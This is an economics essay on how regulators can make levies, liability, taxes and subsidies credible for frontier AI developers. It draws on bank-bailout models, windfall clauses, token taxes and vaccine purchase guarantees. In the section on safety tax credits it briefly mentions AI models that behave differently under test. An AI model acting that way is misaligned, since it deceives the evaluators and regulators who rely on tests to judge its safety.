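In their model, each bank chooses how much to invest and how much cash to keep for a crisis. Keeping less cash lets it invest more. If a crisis comes, a bank without cash has to shrink unless the central bank makes borrowing cheaper by cutting interest rates. But low rates affect the whole economy, so they also finance bad projects elsewhere, and this cost is the same whether one bank needs help or all of them do. If the banks have kept no cash, the central bank rescues them when

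(B − s) · i ≥ L

Here i is the banks' total investment, B is the value the authorities place on keeping each unit of it going, s is the subsidy savers pay per unit, and L is the fixed cost of low rates. A rescue is worthwhile only if enough investment is at stake, so the authorities will help banks that all run short of cash together but not a bank that runs short alone. As Farhi and Tirole put it, "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles."

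In a model that lets banks choose which events would put them in distress, the banks all choose the same ones. This is the opposite of the usual advice in finance, to hold investments that do well when others do badly.

A small extension of the running example shows how a levy could have a similar effect. Suppose there are several identical developers whose models share the same possible danger, and that each unit of levy is now worth an extra quarter of a unit to society because the state can reduce other taxes. Collecting the last 60 of a 100-unit levy then brings a benefit of 15. If one developer closes while its rivals stay open, its users switch and lose only 10, so the regulator collects. If all the developers would have to close, the users have nowhere to go and lose 60 for each, so the regulator forgives. A developer's expected cost, including any safety work, is as follows:

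| | Rivals do the safety work | Rivals skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer does the work | 14 | 14 |
| Developer skips it | 20 | 8 |

Each developer does best by being careful if the others are careful and careless if they are not, so either pattern can sustain itself. Developers prefer that everyone be careless, in which case each expects to pay 8, but this costs society 20 per developer, compared with 14 when everyone is careful.

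In *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation* (Chari and Kehoe, 2013), the prospect of a costly bankruptcy makes managers work hard to keep their firms healthy. A government that sees firms about to fail can tax the healthy ones to prevent the bankruptcies, and managers who expect this make too little effort. If the government is impatient enough, even the best outcome includes some rescues, whereas an economy without regulation in Farhi and Tirole's model may be lucky and have none.

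### Regulation that removes the reason to forgive

Both pairs of economists propose regulating banks beforehand so that the government will not want to rescue them, rather than relying on a firmer promise not to. Farhi and Tirole derive a minimum holding of cash or, equivalently, a cap on short-term debt. Banks that meet it can survive a crisis at normal interest rates, so the central bank gains nothing by cutting rates. Chari and Kehoe derive a limit on debt, which *A Proposal to Eliminate the Distortions Caused by Bailouts* (Chari and Kehoe, 2016) combines with a tax on the size of financial firms, because each firm that grows adds to the losses that tempt the government to step in. They conclude that regulation should be strictest where the authorities have the strongest incentive to intervene.

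The equivalent for a frontier developer would be a reserve or an insurance policy. In the running example, a developer that held an extra 60 in safe assets could pay the full levy and keep its service open. The regulator would then have no reason to forgive the levy, and the developer would do the safety work. Slightly more than 30 extra would also be enough, because the developer could then pay more than 70. Posting a bond in advance works in a related way.

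The state should be wary of paying for such reserves. Farhi and Tirole find that subsidising banks' cash holdings backfires because banks use the subsidy to grow, which makes rescues more likely. They note that their model omits one way the subsidy might help.

The state could instead let the company fail but keep its service running. After the 2008 crisis, the United States gave a regulator the power to impose losses on a failing financial firm's unsecured creditors while the firm kept operating. With a similar power over a frontier developer, the state could take the whole company in payment of the levy and sell it as a going concern, wiping out the owners without interrupting service to users. Chari and Kehoe accept that the banking version removes some of the bad incentives, but they dislike giving officials wide discretion to rewrite private contracts, and they find that firms still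 grow too large. In their 2013 model, replacement managers also get less value from a firm than the people who know it. That could be a serious problem for an AI developer if its leading researchers left after the sale.

### How far the bank models apply to AI developers

The link between leniency and the number of companies in trouble is the part of these models that applies best to AI, though it works somewhat differently. Farhi and Tirole's banks fail together because the main rescue tool, a lower interest rate, helps all of them at once, whereas a regulator can waive a levy for one developer alone. In the AI example, the link between developers depends on whether users can switch. The effect would therefore be weak if a rival could quickly take over most of the customers, or if a developer were so dominant that the regulator would forgive it whatever its rivals did.

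Frontier AI also has a few large developers, whereas Farhi and Tirole's banks are each too small to influence policy. In *Does Size Matter?*, Dávila and Walther (2019) study a mix of large and small banks. A large bank knows that its own borrowing makes a rescue more likely, so it borrows more than a small one would. Small banks then borrow more too, because they expect larger rescues. This happens even though the model's government values a large bank no more than ten small ones with the same total assets. By this reasoning, the largest AI developers would have the most to gain from carelessness, and smaller ones would follow them. The result also gives a reason to care about concentration, whereas Farhi and Tirole had concluded that breaking up banks would achieve nothing unless large banks mattered more to the authorities per unit of investment.

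A bank's debt is much easier to observe than a developer's care over safety. The expectation of a rescue encourages banks to borrow, and a regulator can cap that borrowing directly. An AI regulator has no comparable measure of safety work and would have to regulate developers' reserves instead, which works only if developers respond to the levy as the theory predicts.

The evidence is thin even for banks. Dávila and Walther point out that concentration and borrowing cannot simply be compared over time, because regulators tightened borrowing limits while the industry was consolidating. They cite work by Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh on option prices, which suggests that investors expect governments to protect banks as a group. Even a joint failure by AI developers would prove little, because they may share a weakness just from using similar methods, without considering how a regulator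 would treat them.

### Are courts more credible than a tax authority?

Liability lets victims, rather than the officials who set policy, decide whether to collect. This should make the threat more believable, because victims want the money for themselves. In the running example, a tax authority compares a transfer that is worth nothing to society with a loss of 60 to users if the service closes. Victims who are owed 100 gain 60 by refusing to settle for 40, and they lose nothing when the service closes unless they use it themselves. The judge decides whether the developer is responsible and for how much, usually without considering whether the public would miss the service.

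The advantage is greatest for harms of moderate size. When a claim is very large, victims may themselves prefer leniency. For example, if a forced sale of the developer's assets would raise only 30, victims are better off accepting 40 from a company that stays in business. Punitive damages also give the court some of the discretion that makes a tax authority hard to predict, because a judge or jury chooses the amount after seeing the outcome.

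A court also cannot stop the government from stepping in. Chari and Kehoe think governments cannot feasibly bind themselves by law never to rescue firms. Whatever the statute says, they expect a government facing widespread bankruptcies to find a way to tax citizens and buy up the debts. The same government could let a court order a developer to pay 100 and then pay 60 of it from public funds. The developer would pay 40, as it would have under the forgiving tax authority, and its expected saving from the safety work would again be 4. The victims would be paid in full, so they would have no reason to object.

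## Taxing developers' gains after they succeed

A regulator may also promise not to tax a developer's profits, or to tax them lightly. The risk that it later takes more than it promised, known as hold-up, matters most for a technology in which most projects fail and a few earn enormous returns.

Suppose a project costs 15 and returns 200 with probability 1/10, and otherwise returns nothing. The expected return is 20, so an untaxed developer that cares only about averages goes ahead and gains 5. If it expects to lose a share t of the winning 200, it goes ahead only when

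(1/10) · 200 · (1 − t) ≥ 15

so any expected levy above 25% stops the project. A 30% chance that the state will take everything stops it just as a certain levy of 30% would.

After a success, officials see a developer that spent 15 and has 200. A levy of 60% would leave it 80, more than five times what it spent, and might look lenient. The levy can't deter investment in that project, which is already finished. But if the developer had foreseen the levy when its chance of success was one in ten, it would have expected to get back only 8 after spending 15, and would never have started. Ten such projects cost 150 and return 200 on average, so the industry gains only 50. Officials can see the winner's profit of 185 much more easily than the losses of the other nine.

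A state that could commit to a 25% rate would collect 5 per project on average, whereas a state that nobody trusts collects nothing. Reputation may not be enough to stop the state from raising the rate once a project succeeds. Taking the whole 200 instead of 50 brings in an extra 150 now. With one project per period and a discount factor of 0.9, losing 5 on every later project costs 45 today. A state interested only in revenue would do better by keeping its promise to a single winner only if at least four similar projects started each period.

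### When a levy on success does little damage

The damage is small if the gain is mostly rent, meaning a return above what the developer needed to undertake the project. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, note that a state can tax rent without changing what anybody does. If the project cost 2 instead of 15, the developer would go ahead under any expected levy below 90%. Some AI profits may be rent, for instance if they come from market power or from a dataset that nobody can reproduce.

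It is hard to tell rent from the reward for an earlier risk. In the original example, the true rent is 5 out of an expected 20, which is why the limit is 25%, but after a success, 185 of the 200 looks like rent. Korinek and Lockwood describe a tax that could in theory separate the two, because the state shares in costs as well as returns. At a rate of 60%, the state would pay 9 of the 15 in costs and expect 12 back, while the developer would pay 6 and expect 8, so the project would still be worthwhile. They warn that treating gains and losses alike is difficult in practice. The state could also raise its share after a success.

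If the law sets a 20% levy before the developer invests, the project goes ahead and the state breaks no promise when it collects. A 40% levy would stop the project however early the state announced it. But even a fairly high definite rate may do less harm than a vague warning that AI companies will have to pay something, because developers who have only the warning must allow for confiscation.

Slower investment may also be desirable if development is itself risky. If the project imposed an expected harm of 8 on other people, society would lose 3 from it on average, so a levy that stopped it would make society better off. But a levy on profits is a crude tool, because it discourages safe and dangerous projects alike and doesn't fall when the developer takes more care.

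### The Windfall Clause

The developer, rather than the state, could make the promise. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed that AI companies sign a binding contract to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits for the common good, for instance to people who had lost their jobs to AI.

The amount depends on the company's annual profit before tax as a share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. O'Keefe and colleagues treat roughly 1% as the point at which profits become a windfall. Their illustrative schedule works like income tax brackets:

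| Profit as a share of gross world product | Share of profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In an example from O'Keefe and colleagues, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It donates nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, for a total of about $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. Under this schedule, a company would donate a quarter of its profit only once that profit reached about 13% of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history whose profits had reached even 1% of world output, and Apple's in 2018 were about 0.06%. They included the small payments on profits below 1% partly to make it harder for a company to claim later that it had never meant to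 be bound.

A company might sign because the promise costs little at first and brings immediate goodwill. An earlier paper, also called *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), considers a company with a 1% chance of reaching the $5 trillion outcome, after which it would owe the same donation every year. The paper puts the expected cost at about $650 million in present value. With a 50% chance, the same calculation would give more than $30 billion. A company with a clear prospect of a windfall is therefore much less likely to sign.

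After signing, the company would have its own reason to break the promise. It could try to move profits to a subsidiary, pay them out as dividends, or sell its AI systems to a company that hadn't signed. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that the contract can count the profits of the whole corporate group, that a company can't lawfully pay dividends out of money it owes, and that the proceeds of a sale would count as profit. They accept that other loopholes probably remain. Investors might also prefer companies that hadn't signed, so O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the donations in shares that rank behind those of new investors.

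The clause does not bind the state either. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company with windfall profits could face immense political pressure for taxation or expropriation anyway, so donations might reduce the demand for a levy. But a legislature could still tax what was left. They suggest that the contract could excuse the company from donating if donations and taxes together exceeded some threshold. This would protect the company, but the state could then raise taxes to take money that would have been donated, at little extra cost to the company.

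### Sharing the prize in an AI race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers windfall clauses as a way to slow a race. Two rivals compete to deploy artificial general intelligence, which in the model gives the winner overwhelming power. Write V for the value of the prize, I for the cost of deploying, π for the probability that the system is safe, and D for the damage each rival suffers if it is not. S is the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The winner expects

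(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the loser expects

SπV − (1 − π)D

A rival expects the same damage whether it goes first or second, so the damage doesn't affect its choice. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however bad the disaster. A planner who counted the damage to both rivals would wait until V exceeded (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose that I is 10, π is 1/2 and D is 50. If the winner takes everything, the rivals race to deploy once the prize is worth 20, whereas the planner would wait until it was worth 120. Between 20 and 70, a rival deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more by going second. Giving the loser a quarter of the prize raises the rivals' threshold from 20 to 40. To raise it to the planner's 120, the loser's share has to be

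S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

which is about 42% here. With an equal split, neither rival gains from going first at any value of V, and the race ends.

In Tan's model the shared money goes to the losing rival, but the Windfall Clause is meant to benefit the public. Payments to the public reduce the winner's prize without making second place more valuable, so they have to be twice as large to have the same effect. With the same numbers, a levy for the public would have to be about 83% to match a 42% share for the rival. A levy this high would normally be a clear example of hold-up, but here it is meant to discourage early deployment.

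The result depends on each rival assuming that if it holds back, the other will deploy. Tan defends this assumption for a race that is already under way, but if the other might also wait, the size of the disaster matters again. Sharing also works only if the rivals believe before deployment that the winner will hand over part of the prize afterwards. But the model assumes that the winner will by then dominate the loser, so it is hard to see who could enforce the transfer.

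### Current proposals to tax AI

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation. The risk of hold-up depends largely on whether the state sets tax rates before or after it knows which developers have succeeded.

A compute tax, or FLOP tax, charges for the calculations that chips perform in training and running AI models. National Law Review's *Will Businesses be Taxed for Using AI?* explains that the model's provider would pay it. If the tax applies to training, the state sets the rate and collects the money before the project succeeds or fails. In the earlier example, a compute tax of up to 5 would leave the project worthwhile and raise as much on average as taking 50 from each winner. But it would raise the cost of every attempt. Korinek and Lockwood think compute taxes would mostly discourage useful investment until AI systems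 themselves absorb a large share of the economy's resources.

Taxes on electricity have similar timing, except that data centres also use power to run models after release, so part of the tax bill grows with a model's success. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Congress, progressives including Senator Elizabeth Warren are floating plans that range from token taxes to an excise on data centres' energy, according to *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* (Bramwell, 2026).

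Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process and that providers charge for. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, favour a percentage surcharge on tokens at the point of sale. A legislature can set the percentage before a developer succeeds, and the payments then grow with use. But a low rate on sales may be a high rate on gains. Suppose the winner's 200 is 500 in sales minus 300 in running costs. If the developer can't pass the tax on to customers, a 10% surcharge takes 50, which is already the most the project can bear.

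Irwin and colleagues would tax use by final consumers but not by businesses, and would set different rates for different families of models, because the number of tokens in the same text varies with the model and the language. Separate rates make sense for measurement, but they could bring back hold-up, because an official who sets a family's rate after release already knows whether that family is lucrative. Setting a formula for the differences before release would leave less room for this.

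A US bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs if AI causes mass unemployment, with the money going to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). If Congress passed the bill now, its terms would be in law before the unemployment it is meant to address. In Britain, the Oxford professor Ben Ansell has proposed an international token tax in a report for the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank. He says an "AI unearned rents tax" could be needed if the token tax fails (The National, *Tax on AI tokens could fill UK fiscal slump*, 2026). Unless the government set the terms of this second tax in advance, it would choose them after seeing who had made the money.

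The proposal closest to a capital levy is Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Faivre and Cen describe it as a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, that would start a public investment fund. Congress would set the rate after these companies had become large, so investors would have good reason to wonder whether a second tax would follow. Korinek and Lockwood reject surprise levies on existing capital as impractical for this reason, but they favour public shareholdings as a way for the state to benefit if AI succeeds. Owning shares might also slightly discourage the state from taxing a company again, since a government that owned a tenth of the company would bear about a tenth of any later tax on it.

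Ramzanali also lists a windfall profits tax. The state could write its threshold and rate into law years ahead, much like the brackets of the Windfall Clause, or choose them after the windfall arrives.

In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg of the search company DuckDuckGo suggests setting a surcharge now, for example 10%, and holding the money in a fund outside the general budget that the law reserves for workers displaced by AI. He would decide later what form the support should take, because nobody yet knows which industries will lose jobs or when. Developers would know the rate while they were still investing, and the state would have some money before a crisis, which should reduce the pressure for an emergency levy on the developers that had succeeded.

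The plan does not stop a later legislature from raising the rate or changing the law that protects the fund. A large fund would tempt politicians to spend it on something else. If the fund were too small to support the workers who needed it, politicians would be tempted to make the most successful developers pay the difference.

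## Paying for safety before the outcome is known

If the state pays for safety work while the developer is doing it, the developer does not have to forecast later policy. In Kydland and Prescott's notation, the payment belongs to π₁, the policy in force during the work, rather than π₂, the policy that follows. Officials may regret the payment after release, but by then the developer has been paid and the work is done. A subsidy can therefore work even if the regulator is too forgiving to collect a levy, or if an election brings in officials with other priorities. Ulph and Ulph (2013), in *Optimal Climate Change Policies When Governments Cannot Commit*, study both dangers for clean technology. In their model, the government wants companies to invest now, but a later government, which may care more or less about the environment, will set the carbon taxes that reward the investment.

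In the running example, the safety work costs 10 and lowers expected harm by 16. Suppose the state pays the developer 10 to do it, or slightly more so that the developer has a reason to accept. The money comes from taxes, which discourage some work and investment, at a loss of, say, 0.3 for each unit raised. Society gives up 13 (10 for the work and 3 from the taxes) to avoid 16 of expected harm, for a net gain of 3.

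| Policy | Does the developer do the work? | Expected total cost to society | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 20 | 0 |
| Levy that the developer expects the regulator to forgive | No | 20 | 0 |
| Subsidy of 10 | Yes | 17 | 3 |
| Levy that the developer expects to pay | Yes | 14 | 6 |

The table omits the value of the levy's revenue. The state could use that revenue to cut other taxes, which would add a little to the levy's advantage.

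On these figures, the regulator should rely on a levy alone only if developers are more likely than not to believe in it, because the levy gains 6 if they do and nothing if they don't. The comparison depends heavily on the cost of raising taxes. If that cost were 0.1 per unit, the subsidy would gain 5, and the chance that developers believe in the levy would have to be five in six for the levy to do as well. If the cost were 0.6, the subsidy would gain nothing.

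A weak levy is still useful alongside a subsidy. In the earlier case where the regulator collects at most 40, the developer expects the safety work to save it 4, so a subsidy of slightly more than 6 is enough to persuade it to do the work. The loss from taxation falls to 1.8, and society gains 4.2.

### Recognising safety work

A levy only requires the regulator to measure harm, but to pay a subsidy, the regulator has to decide before release which safety work is worth funding and then check that the developer has done it. The developer has a strong incentive to relabel ordinary product testing as safety research.

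Let q now stand for the share of the money that buys real safety work, and suppose that the benefit is proportional to it. The subsidy is worth paying only if

16q ≥ 13

so q must be at least 13/16, or about 0.81. If a fifth of the money goes to waste, society would do better without the subsidy.

This threshold assumes that the wasted money pays for useless work, which still takes up engineers' time and computing capacity. If the developer keeps the money as profit instead, society loses only the 0.3 per unit that raising the money costs, and the subsidy is worthwhile whenever q is at least 1/2. A regulator that cares about total welfare should therefore worry more about pointless compliance work than about developers profiting from the scheme, though voters may worry more about the profits.

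Some developers would also have done the work without a subsidy. Paying one of them costs society 3 and achieves nothing, which cancels the gain from persuading another developer to do the work. If they make up more than half of those claiming the subsidy, the scheme does more harm than good.

The regulator must also judge the danger for itself. Because of the cost of taxation, the safety work is worth funding only if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 13/80, or about 0.16, instead of 1/8. With this higher threshold, a smaller underestimate of the danger is enough to make the regulator reject work that is worth funding. Even real safety work may reduce the danger less than it seems to, since some of it also makes the model more capable.

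### Inventors who depend on a later policy

Companies that pollute seldom invent the technology for polluting less. *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* (Requate, 2005) cites a finding that the machinery industry developed 81% of innovations for cleaning up air emissions but used only 5% of them. Such inventors make money only if policy makes pollution expensive, because otherwise polluters don't want their products. A company that sold monitoring software to AI developers would be in the same position if developers bought it mainly to reduce their levies.

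*Pollution permits and environmental innovation* (Laffont and Tirole, 1996) shows how setting a price after the outcome is known can stop research altogether. An inventor can spend money on research that may produce a device for eliminating pollution, and would hold the patent on it. The government sells pollution permits and sets their price after seeing whether the research succeeds. If it does, the government wants every polluter to install the device, so it cuts the permit price to zero. The inventor then has to match that price to sell the device. Because the inventor foresees this, it does no research.

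The patent does not protect the inventor, because the government offers polluters a cheap alternative without copying the device. An AI regulator with good intentions could do the same by cutting its levy once monitoring software existed, so that more developers could afford the software.

The result depends on the government setting its price first and the inventor responding. If both set prices at the same time, and public money is cheap to raise, the inventor can charge what a monopolist would. Laffont and Tirole defend their version by arguing that the government can commit to offering polluters cheap permits.

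A promise to sell a fixed number of permits in advance, and no more later, restores part of the incentive. But polluters keep using the permits they hold, so an invention that could end pollution doesn't reduce it. Laffont and Tirole therefore prefer options, which let the holder either buy a permit at a set price or return the option for a refund. When such an invention arrives, holders return their options to the government and give up permission to pollute.

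The government could also buy the patent, and here it may be too generous. Write G for society's gain from the invention before anyone pays for it, and λ for the loss from raising a unit of tax. If the cost of research rises with the square of the chance of success, the best price to promise beforehand is

G / (1 + 2λ)

whereas the price they would reach by bargaining after the invention is

G / 2λ

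With λ at 0.3, the first is about 0.63G and the second about 1.67G. The government counts the inventor's profit as part of welfare, so each unit it pays costs society only 0.3, and it would rather pay a great deal than delay the invention's use. Before the research, it would refuse to pay that much because the high price would encourage too much research. The government may therefore take everything from an inventor when it controls a substitute, and overpay when it has to negotiate.

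#### Partial improvements

In Laffont and Tirole's model, research either succeeds completely or fails. Montero (2010), in *Prices vs quantities for the development of clean technologies*, lets the inventor choose what fraction of emissions its technology removes. If the government uses a tax but cannot commit to the rate, it sets the rate after the invention, at the damage that a unit of output still causes. A cleaner technology therefore brings a lower tax, and polluters will pay less to avoid a lower tax, so the inventor of a perfectly clean technology earns nothing.

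Montero's formula shows how much this discourages the inventor. If the damage from a unit of pollution is half the highest profit that any firm makes by polluting, and firms' profits are evenly spread, the inventor stops at removing about 58% of emissions even when research is free.

Tradable permits protect the inventor of a breakthrough better than a tax does. The government could force down the price of a very clean technology only by issuing more permits, which polluters would use, so it prefers not to and the inventor keeps its profit. If the technology is only a modest improvement, polluters need both the technology and permits, so the government can push down the inventor's fee without adding to pollution. Permits are then no better than a tax. If the government can commit to its policy before the research, a tax does better than permits.

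Montero also considers a subsidy for firms that adopt the technology. If the government can commit, combining the subsidy with permits achieves the best possible outcome. But the government pays the subsidy after the invention, so it is tempted to cut it if public money costs anything to raise. It cancels the subsidy after a modest improvement, and after a breakthrough it pays just enough to get every firm to adopt. *A note on environmental policy and innovation when governments cannot commit* (Montero, 2011) returns to taxes, permits and adoption subsidies.

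#### Promising a schedule instead of a rate

A government can commit to a policy before research begins and still respond to the result. *Timing and Commitment of Environmental Policy, Adoption of New Technology* (Requate, 2005) compares four policies in a model where one company does research and sells the technology to polluters. Before the research, the government can set a single tax rate or announce one rate for success and another for failure. It can also wait to set the tax until the research is over, or until polluters have also decided whether to adopt the technology. Announcing the pair of rates in advance does best. The inventor can rely on this contingent rule, and it still fits the tax to the technology that exists.

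A single rate or quota fixed beforehand can be worse than no commitment. Montero finds cases where a government using permits does better by waiting to set the quota. The inventor expects a very tight quota after a breakthrough, and so works harder to make the breakthrough. A schedule that promised the tight quota if a breakthrough occurred might have the same effect.

A policy can lead to more investment and still be the worse policy. *Does Government Precommitment Promote Environmental Innovation?* (Petrakis and Xepapadeas, 1998) models a polluting monopolist. In the model, the company makes less effort to cut pollution when the government fixes the tax in advance than when it sets the tax later, presumably in part because cutting pollution can bring down a tax that isn't yet set. Welfare is nevertheless higher when the government commits to the tax in advance.

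#### Subsidies that cover part of the cost

In *Climate Policy and Innovation in the Absence of Commitment*, Datta and Somanathan (2016) study a government that pays a percentage of a clean-energy company's research costs up front, sees how cheap the clean energy has become, and then sets a tax or quota on dirty energy. If dirty energy costs the same per unit however much the industry produces, the government sets the tax just high enough to make dirty energy uncompetitive, and the clean company only breaks even on its sales. Even with a 90% subsidy, the company would lose the remaining 10% of its research costs, so it does no research.

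Under a quota the company may do research, but the subsidy can't improve welfare and may reduce it. If the cost of dirty energy rises steeply as the industry produces more, a subsidy may raise welfare under either instrument.

The effect of a partial subsidy therefore still depends on what the government does later. In the running example, the developer would not do the work for a subsidy of 5 if it expected the regulator to collect no more than 40, because 5 plus an expected saving of 4 is less than the 10 that the work costs.

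### Fines, subsidies and tax credits for AI safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, compares audits, fines and subsidies in a market where one company provides a language model and several competing firms use it. In Tsoy's example, the firms are travel agencies with a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies can both pay for safety training. When the agencies do some of it themselves, the effective amount behind each agency's chatbot is

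(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

In this formula, λ is the price of the agency's safety training, b measures how costly errors from insufficient training are, A measures how strongly the agency's profit responds to its costs, and β measures how quickly training reduces errors.

Fines raise the cost of errors, b, and subsidies lower the price of training, λ. Safety depends only on the ratio of the two, so doubling b has the same effect as halving λ. If β is 1, either change increases the amount of training by about 41%. Fines reduce the companies' profits, however, and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety and profits but need public money. Audits that enforce a minimum level of safety also reduce the companies' profits, and if the minimum is too strict, the provider may leave the market.

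The effect of a subsidy depends on which company receives it. As long as the agencies pay for some training, a subsidy to the provider only replaces their training with the provider's. Total training rises only once the provider does so much that the agencies stop. This is a reason for caution about subsidising frontier developers for safety work that their customers already do. However, Tsoy finds that the provider may invest less than is best for the industry because it cannot recover the full benefit through its fees, and suggests that taxes on the industry could finance part of a subsidy to correct this.

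Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, so the comparison is most relevant to frequent, minor errors. It also depends on companies expecting to pay the fines. If they expected the regulator to waive them, fines would not raise b, but a subsidy would still lower λ.

In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, proposes a tax credit for AI safety research, along with rules that let companies deduct spending on testing and alignment more generously than spending on capabilities. Consumers would get a credit, much like existing tax incentives for energy efficiency, for buying AI products certified as reliable. Companies whose AI endangered the public would face tax surcharges and have to repay their tax benefits.

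Arbel recognises the risk of "safety-washing", in which companies pass off other work as safety research. He would have the US Internal Revenue Service demand detailed documentation and use industry benchmarks, and he points out that it already has experience of evaluating claims for research tax credits. This experience should help it establish that a company did the research. It would be harder to establish whether the research made a model safer, and benchmarks would again face the problem of models that behave differently under test.

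Repayment alone would not deter false claims. In the running example, an honest developer spends the 10 it receives, while a dishonest one keeps the money unless officials catch it. If they catch one in four, the total penalty must exceed 40 to deter cheating, and 40 is the most the developer could pay without closing. Arbel's surcharges are therefore essential to his plan.

Reclaiming the subsidy whenever a model does harm would also discourage honest developers. A careful developer's model still has a one-in-five chance of being dangerous, so the developer would expect to repay 2 of the 10, and the remaining 8 would not cover the work. The state would have to offer 12.5 to leave an expected 10. It would also have to be willing to collect the repayment, which is effectively an ex post levy.

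### Payments by instalment and rescues

Few governments would pay the whole subsidy before the developer did any work, but if they pay in stages, the developer has to rely on their promise to make the later payments. Suppose the state pays 5 at the start and owes 5 on completion. Once the work is complete, refusing the second payment saves society the 1.5 it would lose through taxation, and the work remains done. A developer that expects the state to refuse will not start. Governments are more tempted to break such promises when payments run for decades, as when Spain cut the tariffs it had promised to investors in solar power.

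The developer can exploit the arrangement too. Suppose that halfway through, finishing would cost another 5 and bring society a benefit of 16, and that half-finished work is useless. Since money paid to the developer costs society only 0.3 per unit, the state would rather pay as much as 36 than see the developer stop. Laffont and Tirole mention this kind of blackmail by an irreplaceable inventor. Smaller, more frequent payments would leave the state less to gain by refusing any one of them, but wouldn't weaken the developer's position just before the end.

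Subsidies can also make the state more reluctant to let a developer fail. If only the developer's staff can maintain the safety work the public paid for, a bankruptcy would destroy that work along with the service to customers. The developer might then take greater financial risks because it expects a rescue. The state could reduce this problem by requiring developers to publish publicly funded methods, or by funding independent laboratories, so that the work would survive a bankruptcy.

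### Purchase guarantees for vaccines

The state could pay only for success, either by offering a prize for a safety method that met a published standard or by guaranteeing to buy one. It would not have to know which laboratory was best or whether any of them was working hard. But the inventor would have to spend money before being paid, so the state would again need to make a believable promise. Laffont and Tirole doubt that one administration can promise an inventor a prize that the next would have to pay.

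The most developed response is the advance market commitment, a binding offer to subsidise purchases of a product that nobody yet supplies on the terms the buyer wants. An evaluation published by Gavi, an alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, traces the idea to the economist Michael Kremer in 2000. Vaccine makers had little reason to serve these countries, where customers could not pay much. They also faced hold-up, because once they had paid for research and factories, buyers could insist on a price that barely covered the cost of making each dose.

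NBER's *Price Guarantee Spurred Vaccine Development for Poor Nations* explains advance market commitments, in which donors promise to add a fixed amount per dose if a company develops the specified vaccine and sells it close to the cost of manufacture. Suppose development costs $120 million and each dose costs $2 to make. If the company expects buyers to push the price down to $2, it won't develop the vaccine, because it would never recover the $120 million. If donors promise to add $3 to each of the first 50 million doses, the company receives an extra $150 million and goes ahead, and poor countries still pay $2 per dose.

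Companies that accept the premium on initial doses also agree to keep supplying the vaccine at lower prices over the longer term (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011, *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*). Without this condition, a company could collect the premium and then leave the market or raise its price.

In 2009, donors began a pilot of the scheme with vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five countries and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion, according to *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020). *Pneumococcal Advance Market Commitment*, a review of the pilot's lessons, describes the promise as a legally binding commitment to buy on terms set in advance.

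Kremer and colleagues report that companies have developed three vaccines, which have reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. This is good evidence that a group of governments can make such a promise and keep it on a large scale. It is weaker evidence that the promise caused the research, because companies already sold a pneumococcal vaccine in rich countries and may have needed the guarantee mainly to expand production. *Unjournal Evals*, which reports outside assessments of Kremer and colleagues' paper, also says that the paper's estimates could be checked further in obvious ways.

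A purchase guarantee for AI safety would need an equally clear specification. Donors can define a vaccine by the disease it prevents and test it in trials. A government could perhaps do the same for a narrow product, such as software that blocks a known type of attack on a model's safeguards. It could require developers to pay part of the price, so that it did not buy a product that met the specification but that nobody wanted to use. A guarantee to buy "a safe frontier model" would be much less useful, because officials would have to decide whether the model qualified after the work was done, and an inventor would have to guess what they would decide.

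## How later charges and cancelled subsidies worked for earlier technologies

In several older industries, governments have imposed charges after companies had invested, and have sometimes cancelled promised payments. Four questions help compare these cases with the theory: what the government promised before companies invested, what it later charged or withdrew, whether companies could have foreseen this, and how they responded. The cases are a poor guide to how often governments keep their promises, because they are famous ones and researchers study broken promises more than kept ones.

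### A nuclear premium set by formula

The clearest example of a formula fixed in advance is the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Each reactor's operator has to carry $500 million of insurance. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to a ceiling, by paying a "retrospective premium". They owe nothing unless the accident happens. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, gives the ceiling as about $158 million per reactor and counts 95 reactors in the pool. If the damage is D million dollars and exceeds 500, the premium per reactor, in millions, is therefore the smaller of

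(D − 500)/95 and 158

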